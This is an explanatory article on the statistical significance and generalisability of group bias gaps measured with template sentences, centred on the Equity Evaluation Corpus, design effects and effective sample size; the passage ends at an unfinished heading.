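# Statistical significance and reproducibility of fairness gaps measured on small sets of template sentences

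## How template sentences are used to measure a group gap

Researchers who test language software for social bias often write the test sentences themselves. They start with a *template*, a sentence pattern with blanks such as "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]", and fill the blanks with every combination of *fillers*, which are words, phrases or names. Two sentences that differ only in the words that signal a group, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", make a *counterfactual pair*. The researchers then run the sentences through a model and calculate the *group gap*, the average difference in its output between two social groups.

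The reasoning behind the pair is causal: if a tester changes one thing in the input and the output changes, that one thing is responsible. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, give the example of a sentence about an irritating conversation with "that boy". The tester may turn the boy into a girl, but not into a woman, which would change the age as well, nor into a sister, which would bring in a family tie. Over N such pairs the gap is

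gap = (1/N) × Σ (score of sentence *i* with group *a* − score of sentence *i* with group *b*)

The average gap is zero both for a model that ignores the group and for one whose errors for and against the group cancel. Tests of current language models still use this average. For example, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines its "Parity Gap" as the mean, over many contexts, of a model's preference for one target minus its preference for the other.

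Templates are popular because measuring a gap on real text is harder. A researcher needs a test set in which someone has marked the group that each text concerns, and even then texts about women and texts about men will differ in topic, length and much else. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, point out that templates need no such labels and that a handful of them yields thousands of test sentences with little effort. They also note that template sentences are very short, that each conveys a single idea, and that most studies use few templates, often fewer than ten. Some fill-in tests use many more base sentences. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) starts with 550 and adds 26 variants of each, which makes 14,850 items.

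### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced a much-copied example of the thin kind, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, to test software that estimates how strongly a text expresses an emotion. The corpus has eleven templates. Seven have a blank for a person and a blank for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION]". The other four are neutral and have a blank only for a person, as in "[PERSON] has two children".

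Sixty fillers fit the person blank. Forty are first names, such as Ebony, Alonzo, Amanda and Adam, with ten for each combination of female or male and African American or European American. The other twenty are noun phrases in female and male pairs, such as "my mom" and "my dad", or "she" and "he". The emotion blank is filled from one of two lists, one for how a person feels ("furious", "glad") and one for situations ("vexing", "hilarious"). Each list has twenty words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Each emotional template therefore produces 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences, and the seven together produce 8,400. The four neutral templates add 60 each, for a total of 8,640.

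The corpus served as a second test set in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a public competition on emotion in tweets. Fifty teams submitted systems that predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or the valence (how positive the tweet is), on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers told them only that the extra sentences were of unknown origin, and revealed the purpose afterwards. Kiritchenko and Mohammad examined the resulting 219 submissions, each containing one system's predictions for one of the five tasks. Most systems were support vector machines or small neural networks, so the results do not describe today's models. The corpus has no correct intensity scores, but the method does not need them, because "My mom feels angry" and "My dad feels angry" should get the same score whatever the correct score is.

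Noun phrases are compared in pairs, such as "my mom" and "my dad" in the same template with the same emotion word. A first name has no natural partner of the other gender, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the mean score over the twenty female names with the mean score over the twenty male names. Each combination of template and emotion word gives eleven gender comparisons, ten from the noun phrases and one from the names. The 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 combinations give 11 × 144 = 1,584 pairs of scores. Only the names indicate race, so each combination gives one race comparison, African American names against European American names, for a total of 144.

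Averaging across names reduces the effect of any single name's quirks. But it also leaves the names, which appear in two thirds of the sentences, with only one in eleven of the gender comparisons.

### From score differences to a verdict

Each submission has 1,584 gender differences, female minus male, and their mean is its gender gap. That mean will almost never be exactly zero, even for a system with no gender bias. A significance test checks whether it is further from zero than chance would easily explain. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true mean difference is zero, and requires an estimate of how much the mean varies by chance.

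The standard of comparison is the *standard error*. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains it with blood sugar. Suppose 36 people from one city have a mean of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30, which is roughly the typical distance of one person from the mean. Other groups of 36 would give slightly different means. The standard error is the standard deviation of those means if the sampling were repeated many times. Dividing the standard deviation of the one sample by the square root of its size gives a good estimate without any repeats, in this case 30/√36 = 5.

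Two standard errors on either side of the mean give an approximate 95% *confidence interval*, here 96 to 116. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the true value. This rate, called *coverage*, describes the procedure rather than any particular interval.

The paired t-test, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran on every submission, puts these pieces together:

t = mean difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

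The *p-value* is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a small p-value shows that the data fit poorly with the whole set of assumptions, but does not show which one is wrong.

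A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each of 219 submissions. At that threshold, about 22 tests would be expected to come out significant by chance even if no system treated the groups differently. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a gap counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

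With 1,584 pairs, even a small gap can pass this strict threshold. The t-value has to exceed roughly 3.9, and √1,584 is about 40, so a mean difference of about one tenth of the standard deviation of the pair differences is enough. If that standard deviation is 0.03, a gap of 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale is significant.

### What the 219 submissions showed

The table gives the number of submissions for each verdict in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's analysis of the full corpus.

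| Task | Submissions | Gender: no significant gap | Gender: higher for female | Gender: higher for male | Race: no significant gap | Race: higher for African American names | Race: higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
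| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

For anger, 12 of 46 submissions showed no significant gender gap. Across all five tasks, 167 of the 219 submissions had a significant gender gap and 186 had a significant race gap. For fear, systems more often gave the higher score to the male sentence, while for joy and valence they usually gave it to the female sentence. Sentences with African American names tended to get higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for joy. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that these tendencies match common stereotypes.

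Among submissions with a significant gap, the average differences were small, at 0.03 or less (3% of the scale), although a single pair could differ by as much as 0.34. Whether a consistent 3% difference matters depends on what someone does with the scores.

### Why the "not significant" systems had the larger differences

The submissions with no significant gender gap for anger surprisingly had larger average pair differences (about 0.04) than those with a significant gap (about 0.02). The same was true for fear, joy and sadness.

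Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the score differences separately for pairs in which the female sentence scored higher and pairs in which it scored lower. For anger, these averages are +0.042 and −0.043 in the "not significant" group, and +0.019 and −0.014 in the group that leaned female. The systems in the "not significant" group reacted strongly to the gender swap, but the increases and decreases cancel out.

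Two invented systems illustrate how the t-test treats consistent and inconsistent differences. The first differs by +0.042 on half of its 1,584 pairs and by −0.043 on the other half. Its mean difference is −0.0005, its standard error is about 0.001, and t is about −0.5, which is far from significant. The second differs by +0.019 on 60% of pairs and by −0.014 on the rest. Its mean difference is only about 0.006, but its standard error is 0.0004 and t is about 14. Real differences vary more than this, so real t-values would be lower, but the second system would still have the larger one. A system can therefore treat "my son" and "my daughter" very differently in individual sentences without showing a significant gap, while a small but more consistent difference can be significant.

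A gap that is not statistically significant does not show that a system is fair. Most of the submissions without a significant gap were also inaccurate at scoring real tweets, which suggests they were more likely erratic than even-handed.

The worst-performing system may have inflated the contrast. Its differences ranged from −1 to 1, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad left it out of their plots. If the averages include it and it fell in a "not significant" group of about twelve systems, a typical difference of 0.3 from it would add 0.025 to the group's average. The pattern also doesn't hold for valence, where the "not significant" group averaged +0.020 and the group that leaned female averaged +0.023.

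The reverse error, taking a small p-value as a sign of a large gap, is just as easy to make. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar published the American Statistical Association's warning that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough.

In this corpus, whether a gap is significant depends heavily on the number of sentence pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender analysis on the four neutral templates alone, which leave 44 pairs. The number of anger submissions with no significant gap rose from 12 to 43 of 46, and the number over all tasks rose from 52 to 190 of 219. The differences themselves were, if anything, slightly larger. Kiritchenko and Mohammad attribute the change to lower *power*, the probability that a test comes out significant when a real gap of a given size exists. The arithmetic supports this explanation.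 With a standard deviation of 0.03, a gap must reach about 0.019 to be significant on 44 pairs, six times what the full set requires. A system with a true gap of 0.01 would nearly always show a significant gap on the full set, but would do so only a few times in a hundred on the neutral one.

### How many pieces of evidence?

Vintar (2025) adapted the corpus to Slovenian, using 22 patterns instead of eleven because of grammatical gender, again with 8,640 sentences. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, gave the English sentences to four small language models, asked for an intensity from 1 to 100, and ranked the models by bias. They reported the difference between average intensities rather than whether it was significant, and found that all four models gave "marginally" higher intensities to women. This avoids confusing significance with size, but without a standard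 error, a reader can't tell a marginal difference from none.

Dividing by √1,584 to get the standard error assumes that the 1,584 differences are independent. Suppose a system scores a sentence by adding up a fixed weight for each word. Leaving aside the one template that also swaps "herself" for "himself", swapping "my mom" for "my dad" then changes the score by the same amount in every template and with every emotion word, so all 144 comparisons for that pair give the same number. The whole data set contains only eleven different numbers, one for each pair, and the standard error is a twelfth of what it would be if it were calculated from those eleven.

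The system might also react to the phrasing, leaning towards women in "I made [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]" but towards men in "The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION]". This is plausible, since Seshadri and colleagues found that 13 of 40 rewordings of these templates changed the conclusion about a newer model. Testing twenty emotion words in each template would then provide a lot of information about that template but very little about others. Statisticians express the resulting loss of precision as a design effect.

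The count of 1,584 pairs depends partly on how the sentences are paired. If Kiritchenko and Mohammad had matched the names one to one instead of averaging them, the same 8,640 sentences would have yielded 4,320 gender pairs. The 1,584 pairs could amount to anywhere from eleven to 1,584 pieces of evidence, depending on how much their differences have in common and which other sentences the gap is meant to describe.

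## Deciding what the measured gap is supposed to generalise to

Suppose a system gives higher fear scores to the male sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The tester could report that it does so in these eleven templates, or that it associates men with fear. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, give a similar pair of titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. The first reports that a brain region reacts more to the three nouns tested, such as "chair", than to the three verbs tested, such as "run". The second reports the same for nouns and verbs in general. Both titles rest on the same data, but the second also covers words that nobody tested, so it needs a different calculation of uncertainty.

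Whether a significance test is right depends on the target, meaning the sentences or situations that the gap should describe. Template tests have three plausible targets.

| Target | What varies if someone repeats the test | What stays fixed | What a p-value refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| These exact sentences | Only the model's output, if it is partly random | Model, groups, templates and fillers | New runs of the same sentences (nothing at all, if the output never changes) |
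| Other sentences of the same kind | Templates and fillers, plus any randomness in the output | Model, groups and the kind of sentence | New sets of templates and fillers of that kind |
| The model's behaviour in use | What people type, the surrounding text and the settings | Model and groups | New samples of real use, which template sentences cannot supply |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that separates the uncertainty for the exact sentences from the uncertainty for others like them. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. For n independent questions,

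variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

The variance within a question comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Asking every question many times removes the within-question variance, which is two thirds of the total, but leaves the third that comes from the choice of questions.

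For someone who cares only about these questions, that last third is not an error. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, as *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out, so the differences between problems are not sampling noise. NIST, the US standards institute, now calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar ones.

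Kiritchenko and Mohammad had every system's score for every sentence in their corpus, so they knew each system's gap on those sentences exactly. Their p-values make sense only if those sentences represent other sentences as well. But swapping one emotional template for a new one would replace 220 of the 1,584 pairs, so the pairs are not independent draws.

Generalising to behaviour in use is harder still. A tool that screens job applications processes long documents in which a name appears among many other details. Even a perfect random sample of short sentences about feelings would not show how such a tool behaves. Showing this would require a sample of real applications, or evidence that gaps on templates predict gaps in use.

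### Fixed and random factors

Statisticians call anything that differs between observations, such as the group or the template, a *factor*, and its possible values *levels*. A factor is *fixed* if the experiment includes every level the experimenter might have used, and *random* if it includes only some of them. Westfall and colleagues give single-digit numbers as an example of a fixed factor, because a study of how the brain responds to them can use all ten. In most psychology experiments, the experimental condition is a fixed factor and the participants are a random one, because other people could have taken part.

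In the Equity Evaluation Corpus, gender is a fixed factor because the claim is about women and men. "She" and "he" are nearly all the common singular pronouns for the two groups, so it is reasonable to treat them as fixed too. Templates, first names and emotion words are random factors for any claim that extends beyond those in the corpus, which contains only a few of the many possible ones. The model is fixed if the claim is about one system, but random if it is about language models in general.

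Whether templates should be treated as fixed or random depends on the claim, and the choice can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. Suppose a system always gives the same sentence the same score, and its template-level gaps average 0.010 over eleven templates, with a standard deviation of 0.020. If the templates are fixed, the gap is 0.010 with no margin of error. If they are random, the standard error is 0.020/√11 = 0.006. With only eleven templates, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors each way, from about −0.003 to 0.023. The system has a gap on these templates, but it might have none on average across others of the same kind.

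### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that language researchers were treating their words and sentences as fixed while drawing conclusions about language in general. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise the argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

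1. Words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as people do.
2. A typical experiment collects many responses to the same word or sentence.
3. Those responses share its idiosyncrasies, so they are not independent.
4. The standard analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for differences between words or sentences.
5. A significant result therefore does not show that the effect would appear with other words or sentences.

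Barr and colleagues illustrate the third premise with cats. A pet-food company gives each cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening, and records 56 meals over 28 days. A t-test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09 in favour of the second recipe. But only seven cats take part, and a cat that prefers one recipe will tend to prefer it at every meal. The 56 meals therefore provide much less information about cats in general than 56 independent observations would.

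In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) extended the argument from words to stimuli, which are whatever an experimenter shows to participants. For example, researchers show people photographs of particular African American and White faces to represent the two categories. These photographs are a sample of those that could have been used. Researchers seldom account for this sampling in their analysis, and the paper shows that the omission can seriously bias the results.

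Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), describes the usual shortcut, which is to average each participant's responses over all the faces in a category and run a t-test on the averages. This hides the differences between faces. Adding participants gives a more precise estimate for those faces but no information about any others.

The difference can be large in practice. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed brain scans of 111 people looking at ten angry and ten fearful faces. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more to the angry faces, with z = 3.3 (z is the difference divided by its estimated uncertainty, and about 2 is enough for significance). When they treated the faces as a random factor, z fell to 0.7. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated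 extreme cases and found that tests which allowed for variation in only participants or only items could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

### Templates and first names

The same argument applies to templates. "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]" represents sentences about people's emotions, and many other patterns would have done as well. Seshadri and colleagues found that some of their rewordings reversed a verdict. The t-test on 1,584 pairs does not account for differences between templates, so a significant gap on these eleven templates does not show that eleven others would produce one.

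However, templates have an advantage over Clark's words. In a comparison of nouns with verbs, an unusual noun affects only one side. A template appears with both groups, so if its wording raises every fear score by the same amount, subtracting one group's score from the other's removes the increase. Critics of Clark have relied on this kind of balance. Seminar slides by Schuurman (2011) summarise the reply of Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that researchers do not always sample their items randomly and independently, and that careful matching and counterbalancing greatly reduce the bias, so that an ordinary test is sufficient.

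Matching removes only effects that are the same for both groups. If the gap varies between templates, subtracting one group's score from the other's does not remove this template-by-group interaction, so even perfect matching within the tested templates does not show what the gap would be on an untested one.

The effects of individual first names are less likely to cancel out, because each name in the corpus belongs to only one group. "Ebony" is also the name of a dark wood, so a system might react to it for reasons unrelated to race. Suppose this shifts the scores for Ebony by 0.1. Averaging over the twenty African American names reduces the effect on the race gap to 0.005, but the same twenty names recur in all 144 race comparisons, so the error is present in every one. Reducing it would require adding names rather than templates.

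### When a fixed list needs no significance test

There is a good case for leaving out significance tests when a claim is only about the sentences on the list. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which recommends how to test language models that screen research abstracts for literature reviews, makes this case for a similar problem. If a tester has the model's decision and the correct answer for every abstract in a review, the data cover the whole population rather than a sample. A benchmark with a single dataset can then omit confidence intervals, provided it reports the full table of right and wrong decisions.

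*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) also treats a benchmark as a finite population. To save money, Wu, Nair and Candès ask each model only some of the questions, and their confidence intervals account for the uncertainty about the rest. If they asked every question, and the model always answered a given question the same way, there would be nothing left to estimate.

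A single pair of applications can also be enough to prove that a screening model treats some applicants differently because of their names. If the model consistently accepts an application from Adam and rejects an otherwise identical one from Alonzo, the tester does not need to sample more pairs to show that such a failure exists. If the model's output is partly random, the tester has to repeat both prompts first, because the same application might get different decisions on different runs.

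But a complete list does not settle which of two models is less biased in general. If model A has a gap of 0.01 on the full list and model B has a gap of 0.02, the order could still reverse on other templates. To estimate how likely that is, the tester has to look at how much the difference between the models varies from template to template. *LLM4SCREENLIT* likewise requires results from several literature reviews to support a claim that one model generally screens better than another.

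A complete list can't show that a model is unbiased either, because a model that treats every pair on the list identically may still treat a pair outside it differently. "Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution", the 2018 paper that introduced the Winogender test of how software interprets pronouns, acknowledges this limit for its own sentences.

If it is unclear which target readers will have in mind, the wider interval is safer. According to *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, intervals proven valid in finite samples for randomly drawn problems remain valid for a fixed list, although they are wider than necessary. An interval for the fixed list must be widened to cover the larger population.

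### Hand-picked templates

Westfall and colleagues argue that stimuli can be treated as a random factor even when experimenters choose them with great care, as they usually do, provided that other stimuli would have served the purpose just as well. By this reasoning, templates can be treated as random even though researchers write them rather than drawing them at random.

This reply shows which kind of claim the researcher is making, but not that the templates are typical. The standard error is still calculated as if they were random draws. If one person wrote all eleven, they may be more like each other than like sentences other people would write, in which case the standard error will be too small.

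Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) recount in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that nearly all research on the "risky shift", the finding that groups make riskier decisions than their members would make alone, used a single set of materials that later proved highly unrepresentative. Treating those materials as a random factor would not have revealed that they were unrepresentative, because the calculation uses only the differences within the set.

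Still, if the claim is general, treating templates as fixed replaces the assumption with a stronger one, that the gap is the same in every template. A tester can respond to the objection either by stating which templates the claim covers or by limiting the claim to the templates tested.

Researchers can declare the wider family using *generalizability theory*, a method for analysing the reliability of test scores. It is used to estimate how far a score obtained under one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate how appropriately learners use a second language. The researcher lists the conditions that could vary, here the prompt, the model and the run, and decides which of each are admissible. The researcher then estimates how much each condition contributes to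 the variation in scores.

The researcher also decides which conditions to fix. Fixing a condition moves some of its variance from the error into the quantity being measured. If the templates are fixed, for example, their quirks become part of the measured "bias". Similarly, if a model gives consistent ratings over many runs of one prompt, that consistency supports conclusions only about that prompt and model. The tutorial calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one".

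For the emotion templates, the declared family might be English sentences of up to ten words in which a person feels or causes anger, fear, joy or sadness. A critic can then object that the family is too narrow, or point to a type of sentence that belongs to it but is missing from the test. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) declares such a family of conditions for a bias test and treats behaviour in use as a separate, unknown target.

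Declaring a family does not make a small sample representative. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three types of prompt as samples from a universe of commonly used strategies, but three is very few. A stronger design is to have several people write, say, 200 templates and draw 30 of them at random, although this supports conclusions only about those 200.

The alternative is to limit the claim. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists often state conclusions broader than their statistical models support, which can greatly inflate the false positive rate. A tester can avoid this by reporting only that, on these eleven templates and with these fillers, the average fear score was 0.01 higher for the male sentences. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, quoted by Westfall and colleagues, complained in the 1960s that many language studies would have "little scientific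 point" if their conclusions stopped at the materials used. That complaint is fair for research on bias in general, but less so for a company that runs the same list on every new version of its model to see whether the scores have changed.

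## Why thousands of sentences from a few templates carry little information

A tester estimating the average gap over a whole family of sentences can get it wrong by writing templates with unusual gaps or by filling them with unusual words. Generating thousands of sentences from a few templates reduces the error from the choice of words but hardly reduces the error from the choice of templates.

To see why, suppose the tester writes T templates and forms m counterfactual pairs in each, which makes Tm pairs. The score difference in any one pair has three parts:

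difference = G + u + e

G is the average gap over all templates of this kind, which is what the tester wants to know. The gap in a particular template differs from G by u, which is the same for every pair in that template. The remainder, e, varies from pair to pair, for example because a system reacts differently to "my mom" when she is "furious" than when she is "glad". B is the variance of u between templates, and W is the variance of e within a template.

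The average over all pairs equals G plus an average of T values of u and an average of Tm values of e. The variance of an average of independent values is their variance divided by their number, so

variance of the average gap = B/T + W/(Tm)

Adding fillers increases m, which shrinks only W/(Tm). With enough fillers, the tester knows the gap in each template almost exactly, but B/T stays the same because the tester still has only T templates from which to estimate the gap in templates that weren't tested. Adding templates increases T, which shrinks both terms.

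Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment instead of individual patients. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a planned trial of support for new mothers. It had 20 midwifery teams in each arm and aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. If the correlation between women under the same team is 0.005, 22 women per team give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the correlation is 0.07, no number of women per team gives that chance.

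### What pairing removes

The formula has no term for a template's overall level because pairing cancels it. That level can account for most of the variation in raw scores. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), language models scored invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, and each profile appeared under names that suggest different races and genders. Differences between profiles accounted for between 77% and 100% of the variance in scores, because some candidates were stronger than others. Comparing names within the same profile removes that variance.

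A correction calculated from raw scores can therefore be badly wrong for a gap. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, has 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt are so similar that, for comparisons between prompts, the 2,400 are worth about 407 independent ones. But all four models answered every prompt, which makes comparisons between models more precise, so according to the paper, the same correction would go in the wrong direction for those comparisons.

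That holds for the prompts' overall levels, but not for differences between models that vary from prompt to prompt. In a bias test the corresponding variation is u, the template-by-group interaction, and its variance B limits how precisely the gap can be estimated.

### Design effect and effective sample size

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between templates:

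ICC = B/(B + W)

For a group gap, B and W must come from the pair differences, not from the raw scores. Substituting the ICC into the variance formula gives

variance of the average gap = (B + W)/(Tm) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The part before the square brackets is the variance that Tm independent pairs would have. The part inside them is the *design effect*, the factor by which sharing templates increases that variance. Dividing the number of pairs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent pairs that would give an equally precise estimate.

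If the gap is the same in every template, the ICC is 0, the design effect is 1 and every pair counts as an independent observation. If all pairs in a template show the same difference, the ICC is 1 and each template counts as a single observation. Between these extremes, the effective sample size rises with m but cannot exceed T/ICC.

The formula assumes that every template has the same number of pairs. Unequal numbers usually increase the loss, and Hemming and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for them. The numbers are unequal in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, where seven templates have 220 gender pairs each and the other four have eleven each.

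### An invented example with seven templates

Suppose a tester uses only the seven emotional templates, which provide 7 × 220 = 1,540 pairs. The numbers here are invented. Within each template the pair differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the seven template-level gaps, female minus male, are

0.045, 0.020, 0.015, 0.010, 0.000, −0.005 and −0.015

Their average is 0.010. A t-test that treats all 1,540 pairs as independent computes the standard error from their overall standard deviation of 0.053, giving 0.053/√1,540 = 0.00135. The t-statistic is then about 7.4, which would be overwhelming evidence of a gap if that assumption held.

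By contrast, a t-test on the seven template-level gaps shows no significant difference from zero. Their standard deviation is 0.0196, so the standard error is 0.0196/√7 = 0.0074 and t is about 1.35. With seven observations, the p-value is about 0.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.008 to 0.028, so the average gap over other templates of this kind could well be zero.

The design effect accounts for the discrepancy:

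1. The variance of the seven gaps is 0.000383. A little of this, 0.05²/220 = 0.000011, is noise left over from within the templates, so B is 0.000372.
2. W is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the ICC is 0.000372/0.002872, or about 0.13.
3. The design effect is 1 + 219 × 0.1295, or about 29.4.
4. The effective sample size is 1,540/29.4, or about 52 pairs.

Even an ICC of 0.13 is a problem with 220 pairs per template, because the within-template variance, 87% of the total, averages out almost completely while the between-template variance doesn't. The next table shows what other designs would achieve with the same B and W.

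| Templates × pairs in each | Total pairs | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10 | 70 | 0.0094 |
| 7 × 220 | 1,540 | 0.0074 |
| 7 × 440 | 3,080 | 0.0073 |
| 14 × 110 | 1,540 | 0.0053 |
| 77 × 20 | 1,540 | 0.0025 |
| 52 × 1 | 52 | 0.0074 |

Doubling the number of fillers barely raises the effective sample size, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 7/0.13, or about 54. Spreading the same 1,540 pairs over 77 templates would cut the standard error by two thirds.

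If the claim covers only these seven templates, the B/T term drops out and the standard error is 0.05/√1,540 = 0.0013, so the average gap is clearly above zero, even with other fillers of the same kind. But that average depends heavily on one template, whose gap is 0.045. Without it, the average would be 0.004.

The figure of 52 is very uncertain because seven templates give only a rough estimate of B. If gaps follow a normal distribution across templates, a 95% interval for the ICC runs from about 0.06 to 0.43, which puts the effective sample size between about 16 and 116. The corpus also repeats the same fillers in every template, which reduces the information further. The calculation ignores this because it treats the fillers in each template as a new sample, but a mixed-effects model can account for it.

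### Measurements from mathematics problems

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much precision a test loses when its problems come from fewer templates. It used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school mathematics questions into 250 templates at three levels of difficulty and generates many variants of each template. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted 20 variants of every template, 64 times per variant.

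Qiu drew thousands of mock tests from these results. Each had 100 problems, the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem, and only the number of templates changed. The score is the percentage of correct answers. The standard deviation of the score over 1,000 mock tests shows how much it depends on which problems happen to be in the test.

| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (percentage points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
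|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 |

The ordinary interval, which treats the 100 problems as independent, extends about 6.8 points either side of the measured score in all four designs. With 100 templates, 6.8 points is about two and a half standard deviations of the score, so the interval nearly always contains the true score. With ten templates it is only about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and the interval misses the true score about half the time. Readers can't detect this from the interval's width. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates does better, but with ten templates its interval still contains the true score only 85% of the time.

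### Predicting the loss from a pilot

Qiu's main question was whether a tester can predict this loss in advance. The recipe has four steps:

1. Label each problem with its source, such as its template, and fix the mix of subjects and difficulty.
2. Estimate the variance between and within sources from other data. These can be earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, or a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.
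3. Predict the standard deviation for each affordable combination of sources and problems, and choose one that is precise enough.
4. After the evaluation, multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

To test the recipe, Qiu estimated the variances on templates from 15 of the original questions, where the ICC was 0.74, and used them to make predictions for templates from the other 85. Qiu predicted that cutting the number of templates from 100 to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52 (both are medians over 20 random splits). On the held-out questions, widening the intervals raised their coverage with ten templates from 0.54 to 0.93.

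The textbook formula gives only √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, which is too low here because the pool of templates is small. A mock test with 100 templates uses up a large share of the pool, so such tests resemble each other more than tests drawn from an unlimited supply would. Qiu's prediction corrects for this. The textbook formula is correct when the templates represent an open-ended family of sentences.

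In Qiu's example, a team with 100 problems wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Based on the pilot, the predicted standard deviation is 3.9 points for 50 templates with two variants each and 6.4 points for 20 templates with five variants each, so the team needs about 50 templates. If it had only 20, doubling the variants from five to ten would lower the standard deviation by about 2%.

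The method has several limits:

- **Size of the pilot.** With six source questions, individual predictions were typically between 38% too low and 20% too high. With 15 or more, the range narrowed to roughly 12% too low to 16% too high. Many bias tests have fewer than 15 templates in total.
- **Cost.** The pilot took 2,560 model calls and a full evaluation only 1,600. A pilot therefore pays only if the tester reuses it for many evaluations or already has the results.
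- **Shared origins.** Qiu first separated pilot and test data by template and then found that most of the pilot's original questions had also reached the test data through other templates. In a bias test, a template and its rewordings would likewise have to stay on the same side.
- **Other scores.** For the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, widened intervals covered the true value only 76% of the time with ten templates.
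- **Cause.** The formula fits any grouping that explains variance. Qiu got a good fit by grouping problems from another benchmark by subject and difficulty, and the problem vanished once every mock test had the same mix.

Qiu also tested the recipe on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from twelve software projects, using the public results of 129 AI systems. Results from ten randomly chosen systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical other system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. But the ICC ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so the prediction can be far off for a particular system. Qiu concludes that the ICC is specific to each combination of model and benchmark, and that neither experiment justifies using one model's ICC to plan the evaluation of another.

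### Why the ICC of 0.74 does not apply to group gaps

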